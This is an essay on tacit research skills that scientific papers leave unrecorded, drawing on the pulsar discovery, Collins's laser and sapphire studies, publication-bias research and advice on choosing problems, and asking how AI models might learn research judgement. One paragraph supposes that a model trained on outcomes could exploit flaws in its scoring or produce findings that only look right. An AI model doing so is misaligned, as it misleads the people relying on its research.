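# Tacit research skills that scientific papers do not record

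## What papers leave out of research

Tacit research skills are what a researcher or research group can do or judge but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. They include picking a problem worth years of work, deciding whether an odd result is a fault in the equipment or a discovery, and knowing when to give up on a project. Students have mostly learned these skills by working beside someone who already had them. They are a form of tacit knowledge, which philosophers and sociologists have studied since the 1940s. The subject now has practical importance because developers want AI models to do research. These models learn largely from text, and scientific papers contain little about how researchers made such decisions.

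### Two discoveries and their published versions

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a doctoral student at Cambridge, was running a new radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed to find quasars. Quasars are very compact radio sources, and compact sources flicker as their radio waves pass through the solar wind. The telescope's pens drew the signals on 96 feet of chart paper a day, which Bell read by eye. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979), the text of an after-dinner speech, she recalled noticing a bit of "scruff" on the charts six or eight weeks into the survey. It did not look quite like a flickering source or man-made interference, and she realised she had seen it before, from the same patch of sky. According to her later lecture slides, the scruff took up half a centimetre in 120 metres of chart and appeared only a fifth of the times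 the telescope observed that part of the sky.

Bell and Hewish decided to examine the scruff with a faster recorder, which would spread the signal out. From late October she went to the observatory every day, and for weeks she recorded nothing but receiver noise. Then she skipped a day to go to a lecture and found that the scruff had come back while she was away. At the end of November she finally recorded it, as a string of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish first thought they must be man-made. In his Nobel lecture he recalled that he could not believe a natural source would behave like this, and that he asked colleagues at other observatories whether they had equipment running that might cause it. Bell, by her own account, was too ignorant to see why the pulses could not come from a star. The group went on to rule out radar bouncing off the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits, a large corrugated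 metal building next to the telescope, faults in the receiver and, half-seriously, another civilisation. Just before Christmas, shortly before the laboratory closed for the night, Bell spotted more scruff from a different part of the sky.

Hewish, Bell and colleagues (1968), in *Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source*, the paper that announced the first pulsar, covered the discovery in one sentence. Soon after the telescope started work, they wrote, "it was noticed" that signals resembling weak interference kept recurring at a fixed position. In the next sentence systematic investigations begin in November. The empty weeks survive only as a remark, in a passage on changes in signal strength, that the source may have been weaker from October to November. Nobody in the paper does the noticing, and nobody decides to carry on when the chart stays blank. The authors were not hiding anything.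 They even listed some of the explanations they had rejected, with the measurement that excluded them. What is missing is the run of decisions that got them as far as having something to measure. (Bell Burnell's version needs some caution too: she warned her audience that after eight or nine years she had difficulty remembering it all accurately.)

In a more recent case from machine learning, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small neural networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. Such networks tend to memorise their training examples, and practitioners usually stop training at that point because the answers on unseen examples are no longer improving. In one experiment, the network got nearly all its training examples right within a thousand steps but took close to a million to get the unseen ones right as well. The paper opens by proposing to study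 generalisation on small datasets, which reads as though the team had gone looking for this effect. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team member training a network went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. The paper's abstract and description of the experiments don't mention the vacation.

The team discovered late generalisation by luck, when a run that should have ended long before suddenly jumped to perfect accuracy. The jump could easily have been a bug, and somebody had to judge that it was worth checking on other tasks and other networks. A reader of the paper learns that late generalisation happens but gets no practice in making that judgement.

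### Medawar's complaint and Polanyi's doubt

Peter Medawar, an immunologist and Nobel laureate, argued in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the text of a 1963 BBC radio talk, that the format of the scientific paper is fraudulent because it misrepresents the thinking behind the work. He was not accusing scientists of falsifying facts. In his account, scientists write the results section as if they had collected the information with no prior ideas, and wait until the discussion to ask whether it means anything. Medawar traced this convention to the theory, which he associated with John Stuart Mill, that science works by induction, starting with neutral observation and then deriving general laws.

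Medawar had three objections to the theory. No observation is neutral, since what people see depends on what they have seen before. Discovering an idea and proving it are separate acts, and Mill treated them as one. And no generalisation that goes beyond the observations can follow from them with certainty. Medawar argued that a scientist starts by expecting a certain result, and uses that expectation to decide which observations are relevant, which methods to use and which experiments to run. Without knowing the expectation, readers cannot see the point of the work described in the paper. He admitted to exaggerating a little, and the pulsar story fits his account only loosely. Bell had no hypothesis about the scruff, but she expected ordinary charts to look a certain way, and the scruff did not match.

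The format has a respectable defence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how a thinker finds a result from how the thinker presents it to the public. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* recounts how authors change the order of events, tidy up their motives and replace the steps they took with steps that readers can check. This helps readers who want to know whether pulsars exist, since the weeks of blank chart are not evidence either way, but it makes it harder to learn how to find the next one. Medawar proposed putting the discussion first, so that the hypothesis comes before the facts. That would help people trying to learn this a little, though they would still see only the hypothesis that survived. Sixty years on, Tregoning (2026) makes the same complaint in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, writing that the way scientists write papers still does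 not reflect how they do science.

Medawar wanted scientists to admit more about how their ideas arise, which assumes that they can. Michael Polanyi was less hopeful. He began *The Tacit Dimension* from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer into the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and their teachers cannot explain in words what they see. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends *from* many small clues *to* the whole they form, and so may never be able to identify each clue. He held that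 scientific discovery is a harder form of this kind of perception, and that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start an inquiry.

The argument for tacit knowledge is weakest where it moves from riding a bicycle to making discoveries. Cyclists' inability to say how they balance does not show that researchers cannot say why they picked a problem. To support this step, *The Tacit Dimension* uses a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you cannot search for it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* replies that the puzzle can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing.

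Knowledge that has not been written down is not necessarily impossible to write down. Bell Burnell easily supplied much of what the pulsar paper leaves out once she had an audience for it. *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, lists further examples of unwritten knowledge, such as which results insiders take seriously and why they have stopped trusting a method that nobody ever refuted in print. The post proposes recording leading people in a field as they talk through how it works and feeding the transcripts to language models, which makes sense only if they can put this knowledge into words.

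Bell's ability to recognize scruff is harder to put into words. She said only that it did not look "exactly like" either of the familiar kinds of signal, and the group had kept a human reading the charts partly because it was difficult to program a computer to tell different kinds of signal apart. But people may be able to learn a skill from examples even if nobody can put it into rules, as the medical students show. The sociologist Harry Collins, known for a study of how laboratories learned to build a laser, later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken.

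### Decisions that leave no record

Choosing problems, judging anomalies and abandoning dead ends are research skills that scientific papers do not record. An anomaly is a result that differs from what the researcher expected, whether because of error, chance or a real effect. A dead end is a line of work that is not worth further effort. All three skills involve research taste, the judgement that guides which problems, methods and results a researcher pursues before anyone knows how they will turn out. Taste leaves few traces, meaning lasting records of research decisions such as notebook entries or logs, and the reasons differ from one skill to the next.

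A paper starts after its authors have chosen their problem. Hewish and colleagues stated in a sentence what the telescope was for. They didn't record what else they might have done with two years of labour and £15,000, and papers have no section for it. A reader can see that the problem was a good one but can't compare it with the alternatives, which is how researchers choose a problem.

Researchers publish anomalies that turn out to be real, but they usually leave out the ones they explain away, along with the explanations. After finding the pulsars, Bell searched miles of old chart and found several faint candidates, none as definite as the four she had. The paper mentions three further sources but none of the faint candidates. This is a serious gap for learners, because judging anomalies consists mostly of correctly dismissing them, and the literature records almost only those that turned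 out to be real.

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) measures how often null results, which are closely related to dead ends, go unpublished. It follows 221 survey experiments from 2002 to 2012 that went through TESS, an American programme that reviews researchers' proposals and runs the successful ones on representative samples of adults. TESS archives every study, so the team could count the ones that never appeared, which is normally impossible. They searched for manuscripts and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies that they could not find in any form. About 22% of the experiments had null results, meaning that the data failed to support all or most of the hypotheses. Researchers never wrote up 65% of these, and published only 20%. They published roughly 60% of the studies with strong results.

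Most of the missing null results seem to have gone unpublished because researchers never wrote them up, rather than because journals rejected them. Among studies that were written up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published. Of the 26 researchers who explained in detail why they had written no paper, 15 believed that null results had no chance of publication, though some of them found their own results interesting. Nine had put the study aside to work on other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

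That 65% comes from one programme in one decade. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* examines later TESS projects and finds the same pattern, but substantially weaker. Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, found that researchers running trials of programmes for parents still write up statistically insignificant effects on test scores at high rates. A survey of over 11,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature is less encouraging. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form and 30% had submitted them to a journal, according to *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*.

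All of these studies count null results, though, which come from finished studies. A researcher who drops an approach after three bad weeks produces nothing to count, so the share of abandoned work that never reaches print is probably higher than any of these figures. Even a published null result doesn't record the decision to stop. Franco and colleagues learned why their respondents gave up only by writing to ask them.

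### What a learner could learn from instead

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each word, adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict, without being given rules. Training on the pulsar paper therefore makes a model better at writing similar sentences, but does little to teach it to go back to the observatory after weeks of blank chart, as Bell did, because hardly a word in the paper depends on her having done so. Training text also includes memoirs, interviews and speeches that describe some research decisions, but these are scarce compared with papers and come mostly from people whose projects worked.

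To learn more than papers record, a student or a model can use three signals: what experts did, what the community thought of the work, and how the learner's own choices turned out.

Imitation learning trains a learner to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Ordinary language-model training is an example, with writers as the demonstrators and the next word as the action. Teaching research judgement this way requires a record of both the situation as it stood at the time and the researcher's choice. In Bell's case, that means the charts of autumn 1967, before anyone knew what the scruff was, and her decision to follow it up. Imitation alone does not show whether a choice was good, so a learner would copy Hewish's first guess, that the pulses were man-made, as faithfully as Bell's persistence.

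The community verdict is a field's judgement of a piece of work, such as journal acceptance or citations, and is distinct from whether the work was right. Verdicts are plentiful and easy to collect, but they exist only for submitted work and can differ from the work's merit. One researcher told Franco and colleagues that a null finding was interesting but had gone no further because the discipline prefers significant results. A learner trained on that discipline's verdicts would also learn to shelve the finding.

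Outcome feedback is information about how a choice turned out, used to improve later choices. For example, a learner investigates an odd signal, finds a pulsar or a faulty cable, and adjusts. For AI models the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and those that score higher become more likely. The developer chooses what to score, and could reward predicted citations as easily as results that hold up. Outcome feedback can expose a mistake that every expert in a field shares, which imitating those experts or relying on their verdicts will not do. But it is often slow, and it covers only the choices the learner actually made. If Bell had given up on her odd signal in mid-November, she might never have found out that it came from a pulsar.

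Whether models can learn research judgement by imitation or need training on results also matters for AI safety. Some people in that field hope that training models to imitate humans is safer than optimising them for results. A model that copies careful researchers will mostly do what people do, which other people can understand and predict. A model rewarded for results may score highly in ways nobody intended, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or producing findings that only look right. Imitation has risks too, because a model can copy carelessness and dishonesty. The larger worry is that copying experts may teach a model to carry out research competently but not to judge what to pursue. Developers who want AI researchers will then have a strong reason to train on outcomes, and will use imitation only for the parts of research where judgement matters least.

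## Identifying the kind of tacit knowledge that is missing

How to recover an unwritten skill depends on why nobody wrote it down. A trick that a competitor keeps secret is easy to record once the competitor agrees to share it. If experts don't know which of their habits matter, interviews will not help, but a visitor who copies the experts may still pick up the right habit. Some judgements may belong to a whole community, so no single member could supply them. Much of what sociologists know about these differences comes from Harry Collins, who spent decades watching physicists try to repeat each other's work.

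### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, and at that pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

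Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

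Laboratories kept some of this knowledge secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always has enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities, which saw each other as competitors, let visitors look around and answered their questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing, and visitors did not know what to ask.

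Other details stayed out of print because the builders did not know they mattered. One was inductance, the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current, which is a problem for a laser that depends on very short pulses. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only from previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Collins later gave a simpler example in an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory could copy the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, without knowing anything about inductance.

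The electrodes did not need to be as accurate as the instructions implied. One laser design used electrodes with a particular curve, the Rogowski profile, and its developers passed on the equations along with the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another made the shapes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

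Imitation served these physicists well because a TEA laser either works or doesn't. (Collins recalled in the interview that a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.) Trial and error had already eliminated the arrangements that failed by the time a visitor arrived. The visitor could benefit from the results of other people's tests by copying what was left, without understanding what made it work.

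Collins called the case untypical. The field was so new that physicists' training had taught them little of what it required, and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus. He believed the argument also held for theoretical work, but admitted he did not know how to study it there directly.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The quality factor of a material, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but for about twenty years nobody elsewhere got much above 50 million. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) follows a group at Glasgow University that passed 100 million in June 1999.

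The experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating, and use a laser to time how long the vibration takes to fade. Friction in the thread or the clamp drains energy and makes the Q look lower than it is, while very few mistakes make it look higher. A low reading in Glasgow was therefore weak evidence against the Russians' result.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had seen how he worked.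 He returned the next summer with another crystal, and after a week of very long days they achieved a high Q. One of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins used the case to list five reasons why one experimenter may know something that another does not.

| Why the knowledge stays hidden | Example | How it passes to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Visitors to laser laboratories got answers only to the questions they asked | A visit, or a fuller account |
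| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realise the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Chekhov used a very short thread, which made each run quicker to set up | Watching each other work |
| Ostensive: words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing can | The right amount of grease on the thread | Showing |
| Unrecognised: the expert does something important without knowing it | Stradivari's varnish, which his apprentices learned to use | Copying, until science explains it |
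| Uncognizable: people can do it without knowing how | Speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases | Long immersion |

Publishing a fact does not always pass on the skill that goes with it. The Moscow group had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not specify how much fat to use because there is no vocabulary for it. Chekhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him, found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and began recording whose grease they had used.

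The group said they mainly learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a value. This is the closest that either study comes to research taste, since he had to decide whether to continue before he knew what continuing would bring. Researchers can also write this kind of knowledge down. Collins proposed that papers state how long a result took and how many attempts still fail, and his made-up example (17 months and around 165 runs) takes only a few sentences.

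Researchers could also repeat the Russian result without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported doing so independently, with tungsten wire in place of silk. People can sometimes rediscover what they have not been told if they are confident enough in the result to keep trying.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for social or practical reasons, and it covers most of the sapphire list. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), Collins holds that relational knowledge can become explicit, that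 somatic knowledge can in the sense that a machine can reproduce the skill, and that collective knowledge cannot in the foreseeable future.

Choosing problems, judging anomalies and abandoning dead ends each draw on more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Researchers could usually say which other problems they considered and why they rejected them, so that part of choosing a problem is relational, though they may prefer not to say. According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that people now withhold promising open directions for fear that someone using AI will get there first. A sense of which problems the field would find important is closer to collective knowledge.

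Jocelyn Bell's ability to spot "scruff" on her charts seems to be somatic knowledge, and a program trained on enough labelled charts might reproduce it. Her familiarity with her telescope's quirks was relational, since she could have explained them to a newcomer. Antony Hewish at first mistakenly believed that the pulses must be man-made, and he was relying on collective knowledge of what astronomers in general thought possible.

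For dead ends, knowing how long a type of experiment usually takes is relational tacit knowledge, as the proposal about reporting failed runs shows, while knowing that a field no longer takes an idea seriously is collective tacit knowledge.

### What physicists learn by talking

If Collins is right, language models should do worst at collective knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue this from an earlier survey. Collins had sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detector design. One called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins and Thorne list eight grounds for this decision and argue that physicists acquire such judgements mostly through conversation in small, closed groups of experts, to which language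 models have no access.

Someone could check five of the eight grounds, at least roughly, in a publication database. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across this article or anything like it by him. He had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper also drew on a narrow circle of authors who cited one another. Collins and Thorne accept that someone could build an index of self-citation, but they point out that the limit would be hard to set, given how often their own paper cites Collins.

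Two more grounds concern the text itself: its style and its resemblance to a type of attack on relativity that physicists had long stopped taking seriously. A model could learn to recognise both from examples, which are plentiful because opponents of relativity have their own journals and a preprint server called viXra. The last ground, which Collins supplied himself, is that training directs physicists' attention towards some work and away from the rest. This explains how physicists come to hold the other seven grounds more than it adds a reason to reject the paper.

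Most of this collective judgement therefore leaves traces, and models trained to predict where papers get published are further evidence of this. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources. They reply that statistical criteria would rule out every radical idea from the start. But a physicist who ignores unknown authors in unknown journals runs the same risk, and two of those surveyed acknowledged that they might be missing something important.

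Records are a poorer guide to the exceptions. Physicists considered Joseph Weber's implausible claims about his detectors because he had earned their respect. They also change their minds in conversation before the change shows up in print, so a model that only reads will lag behind. Collins and Thorne think this need not last, and can imagine a model joining a community of physicists and listening, though it would need structured exposure like that given to students. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still thinks he lacks something that general training in physics would have given him.

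In their main experiment, from April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested twenty models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. They never asked a model to judge the fringe paper. In the original problem, a game-show contestant tries to find a car hidden in one of three boxes. The other two hold goats, and the contestant does better by switching boxes after the host reveals a goat. In the variant, the players have survived an apocalypse. All twenty models still recommended switching, while all ten people whose answers were kept considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail at questions nobody has written about, and seem to improve only when people write down the answers.

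Those models are now old, and the conclusion has not held up well. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which could not have been in anyone's writings. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines may contribute to fields where everyone agrees on the procedures, and mathematics is arguably such a field because anyone can check a counterexample. Their argument is stronger where experts still disagree about what counts as a good result.

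### Whether a model can hold tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a neural network can contain tacit knowledge, using a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies. On this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes something inside it that causes its behaviour, even though the rule is not written anywhere in the system.

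Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, one internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a meaning. For example, the system must use a single mechanism to correctly answer every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, rather than memorise a separate reply to each wording. Third, those inputs must share some property that sends them to that mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding relaxes this condition, since language models give similar inputs similar internal representations, and that may be enough to send them to the same mechanism.

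The evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of the network so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to rewordings of the same question and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as we would expect if the answers shared a mechanism. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and a later study found that changing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not identify where the model stores a fact.

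This supports the idea that a model can hold a skill nobody has stated as rules, provided its training material depends on the skill. It does not contradict Collins and Thorne, who are concerned with how people and models acquire knowledge. But knowing where the Eiffel Tower is differs from research taste, because anyone can put the tower's location into words.

### Recovering unwritten decisions from code

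In machine learning, some of that material is public, because researchers often release their code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built PaperRepro, a system that reads a machine-learning paper and writes a program to reproduce its results. They define tacit knowledge as the implementation decisions, such as how to prepare the data, that an AI agent cannot settle from the paper alone but can settle with more material. Their version of Collins's three kinds depends on what the agent needs in addition:

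- For a relational decision, the agent needs the papers that this one cites, with their code.
- For a somatic decision, it must also run its own program and see what happens.
- For a collective decision, it needs many other programs from the same field, along with the results of running them.

PaperRepro first selects the most relevant cited papers and assembles a draft from their code. It then runs the draft, compares the results with the published ones and repairs it. To learn a field's conventions, it practises on groups of similar papers and keeps the lessons that both recur across a group and improve its results on other papers.

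The team used 191 papers for practice and 30 for checking which lessons helped, then tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. They measured the gap between the generated program's performance and the official program's, as a percentage of the larger figure. A program that did not run counted as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's gap averaged 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for AutoReproduce, the best of five existing systems, using the same underlying language model. Human experts also preferred PaperRepro's code, rating it 8.49 out of 10 on average against 6.23.

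Li and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. On the recommendation papers, the full system had a gap of 10.77%. This rose to 21.77% without the analysis of cited code, to 36.88% without the lessons from other papers, and to 49.55% without the cycle of running and repairing. The effects ranked in the same order on the time series papers. Feedback from running the code contributed more than either form of learning from other people's work, though the scoring may exaggerate this because an undebugged program is more likely to fail to run.

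Li and colleagues' definition of tacit knowledge leaves out the hardest cases. It excludes any decision that nothing in the public material settles, so everything they call tacit can by definition be recovered from that material. Their somatic knowledge does not involve a body, and their collective knowledge includes only conventions that appear in code. PaperRepro also has a known result to aim for, as the Glasgow physicists did. The 40 papers supply the chosen problems and working methods, and their released code does not show what the researchers tried and dropped.

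### When tacit knowledge explains too much

Since Collins's early studies, many scientists have begun to publish their materials, data and procedures in far more detail. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) studied whether this makes experiments easier to repeat. They followed 16 Dutch replication projects, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the project leaders and about 20 other researchers, and observed six of the experiments.

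Many of the researchers had expected to follow the original instructions but had to ask the original authors what the instructions meant. One praised the original paper for its detail but said that the team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. New protocols had the same problem. A laboratory manager on several large replication projects needed written exchanges and video calls with the people who wrote them. People learned some skills by imitation. A research assistant who had to make participants feel stressed learned a "strict and cold" manner by copying her supervisor. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants so that they knew how it felt.

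The study suggests that Collins's findings extend beyond physics and still hold despite better documentation. It is not an independent test, because Brenninkmeijer and colleagues chose the material for this article for its relevance to Collins's ideas.

In psychology, though, missing skill can become an excuse for dismissing failed replications. Replication Index, a website critical of research practices in the field, complains that commentators readily blame failed replications on context or subtle differences in procedure but do not apply the same standards to the original studies. This complaint applies to tacit knowledge too, although it is not specifically about it. If an effect appears only when the experimenter has a manner that nobody can describe, the original paper's claim was too broad.

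Collins called this difficulty the experimenter's regress. To tell whether someone did an experiment competently, you need to know the right result, and to know the right result you need a competent experiment. The Dutch researchers tried to limit the problem by settling in advance, often with the original authors, what would count as a successful replication. That prevents some arguments afterwards, but it cannot show whether a replication failed because the replicators lacked some skill or because the effect was never there.

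Statistical evidence has also not settled whether missing expertise explains failed replications. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* re-examines a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The project's organisers had rated beforehand how much expertise each experiment needed. Replications of the more demanding experiments mostly found effects close to zero, with a few medium or large ones, while the results for the simpler experiments did not split in this way. This pattern would appear if the replicators lacked expertise, but also if complicated experiments tended to give false results in the first place.

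Tacit knowledge is a convincing explanation when people who have the skill can produce something that sceptics without it can check, such as a laser beam. Collins had no such check when he tried to extend his laser study to the early gravitational-wave detectors. He could not tell which laboratories had a working detector, because the physicists were arguing about that themselves.

### From apparatus to judgement

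Nearly all of this research concerns people trying to reproduce someone else's result by making an apparatus or a procedure work. It does not show that choosing or giving up a problem depends on the same type of tacit knowledge. The dismissal of the fringe paper and Chekhov's patience are the best evidence that it might, but both are small cases.

Polanyi used the *Meno* puzzle to argue more generally that scientists must recognise a good problem because they already have some sense of its solution, which they cannot put into words. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, replied in 1976 that a problem is well posed if there is a way to generate possible solutions and a way to test whether one is correct. He also argued that rules of thumb that people can state will guide the search.

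Chuma and colleagues think that later AI systems have proved Simon half right. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a separate program checks them, and a successor has proved open conjectures. But the way the network chooses steps depends on learned numbers that nobody can translate into rules. It developed largely through feedback from the checker, so something like taste can develop from feedback on outcomes, at least where an exact test exists. Someone still has to decide which problems to give the system.

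Some laboratories could clearly build a TEA laser, so the only question was how to pass on the ability. It is harder to tell who is good at choosing research problems, because a choice may take years to prove good or bad, and a successful scientist may have been lucky. Before recording how experts choose, it is worth finding out whether their choices turn out better than other people's.

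## Choosing a problem

Anyone choosing a research problem has to guess how much an answer would matter and whether they can get one. Scientists rarely explain these guesses in print, but a few have written advice for students on how to make them. Grant reviewers make similar guesses about other people's projects, and their scores can be compared with what the projects produced.

### What a researcher has to estimate

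The important problems that remain unsolved are usually hard, since people tend to solve the easy ones first. How hard a problem is also depends on who is working on it. Looking for quasars by their flicker was practical for Antony Hewish's group because its members could build a telescope for the purpose. A group without those skills would have needed years to catch up.

Timing matters because a new method can make a hopeless problem easy, and other people will notice too. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes the resulting trade-off. In a small niche, a scientist can more easily be first but has fewer peers to recognise the achievement. In a crowded field, the potential gains are larger but being first is much harder, though it may be easier for scientists who already have a reputation.

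People easily forget to ask what they would have left if they failed to reach the main goal. Suppose a full solution is worth 10 units and has a 20% chance of success. If failure leaves nothing, the project is worth 2 on average. If failure would still leave a method or dataset worth 2, the average rises to 3.6 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2). That beats a safe project worth 3 with a 90% chance of success, which averages 2.7. With the Cambridge telescope, the safe result was the planned one, a survey of quasars, and the pulsars were a bonus. Heads of laboratories often secure partial results by dividing a long-term problem into projects that a student can finish in three to five years.

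### Procedures that scientists have written down

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent three decades at Bell Labs, gave some of the best-known advice on choosing a problem in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. At lunch with the chemists, he used to ask what the important problems in their field were. Later he asked why they weren't working on them, and he was no longer welcome at their table. Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel, however large its consequences would be. He thought that great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

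In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, Alon (2009), a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, complains that scientists expect each other to work out alone how to choose a problem. Alon graphs each candidate problem by its feasibility, measured for example by how long the project should take, and its interest, meaning how much it would add to verifiable knowledge. A researcher can rule out any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, where a more interesting problem is always a less feasible one.

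Striking out every problem that another beats on all criteria shortens a list a good deal when there are two criteria, but much less when there are five, such as importance, tractability, fit, timing and partial results. If 20 problems had random, unrelated scores, about 4 would remain on average with two criteria and about 14 with five.

Alon chooses among the remaining problems by career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem, because quick results build confidence. A postdoctoral researcher has little time and needs a problem that is both feasible and interesting. Someone starting a laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects. New members of Alon's laboratory are not allowed to commit to a problem for their first three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning.

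The bioengineer Michael Fischbach also tells students to spend months choosing a problem. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) summarises the framework he developed with his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, and teaches as a course. The framework starts with prompts for generating ideas, such as how to improve a current process. It also lists traps, such as picking a problem because it is easy, joining a trend too late and specialising so narrowly that the answer helps no one. Fischbach advises people to settle the goal and stay flexible about the method. Someone interested in both AI and climate change, for example, should not assume that AI is the right tool for the climate problem they care about.

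Another approach, from machine learning, relies less on procedure. It treats taste as an intuition that improves with examples, as a neural network does. But examples arrive slowly. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed, yet wait months or years to learn whether the project was worth choosing. Students can get more from each example by writing down what they expect to happen and by guessing their mentor's answer before asking. They can also start with projects that give quick feedback.

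This advice conflicts with the long search that Alon and Fischbach recommend. A beginner who deliberates for three months is relying on almost untrained judgement, and might learn more from three one-month projects. Alon would reply that a project that looks like a few months' work typically takes years, so a student who plans three quick projects may get stuck in the first. The better approach probably depends on the field. A machine learning student can often run a small test in an afternoon, whereas a biologist may have to breed mice before starting an experiment.

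Hamming and Alon also disagree about whose view of importance counts. Hamming's lunchtime question assumes that chemists can name the important problems of chemistry. Alon regards interest as personal, and warns that conferences and colleagues drown out a scientist's own interests. He suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on Earth. Two scientists who follow this advice should pick different problems, so a student who copied Alon's choices would be ignoring his advice. Fischbach describes a similar trap, in which you copy the process of people you observe without developing your own.

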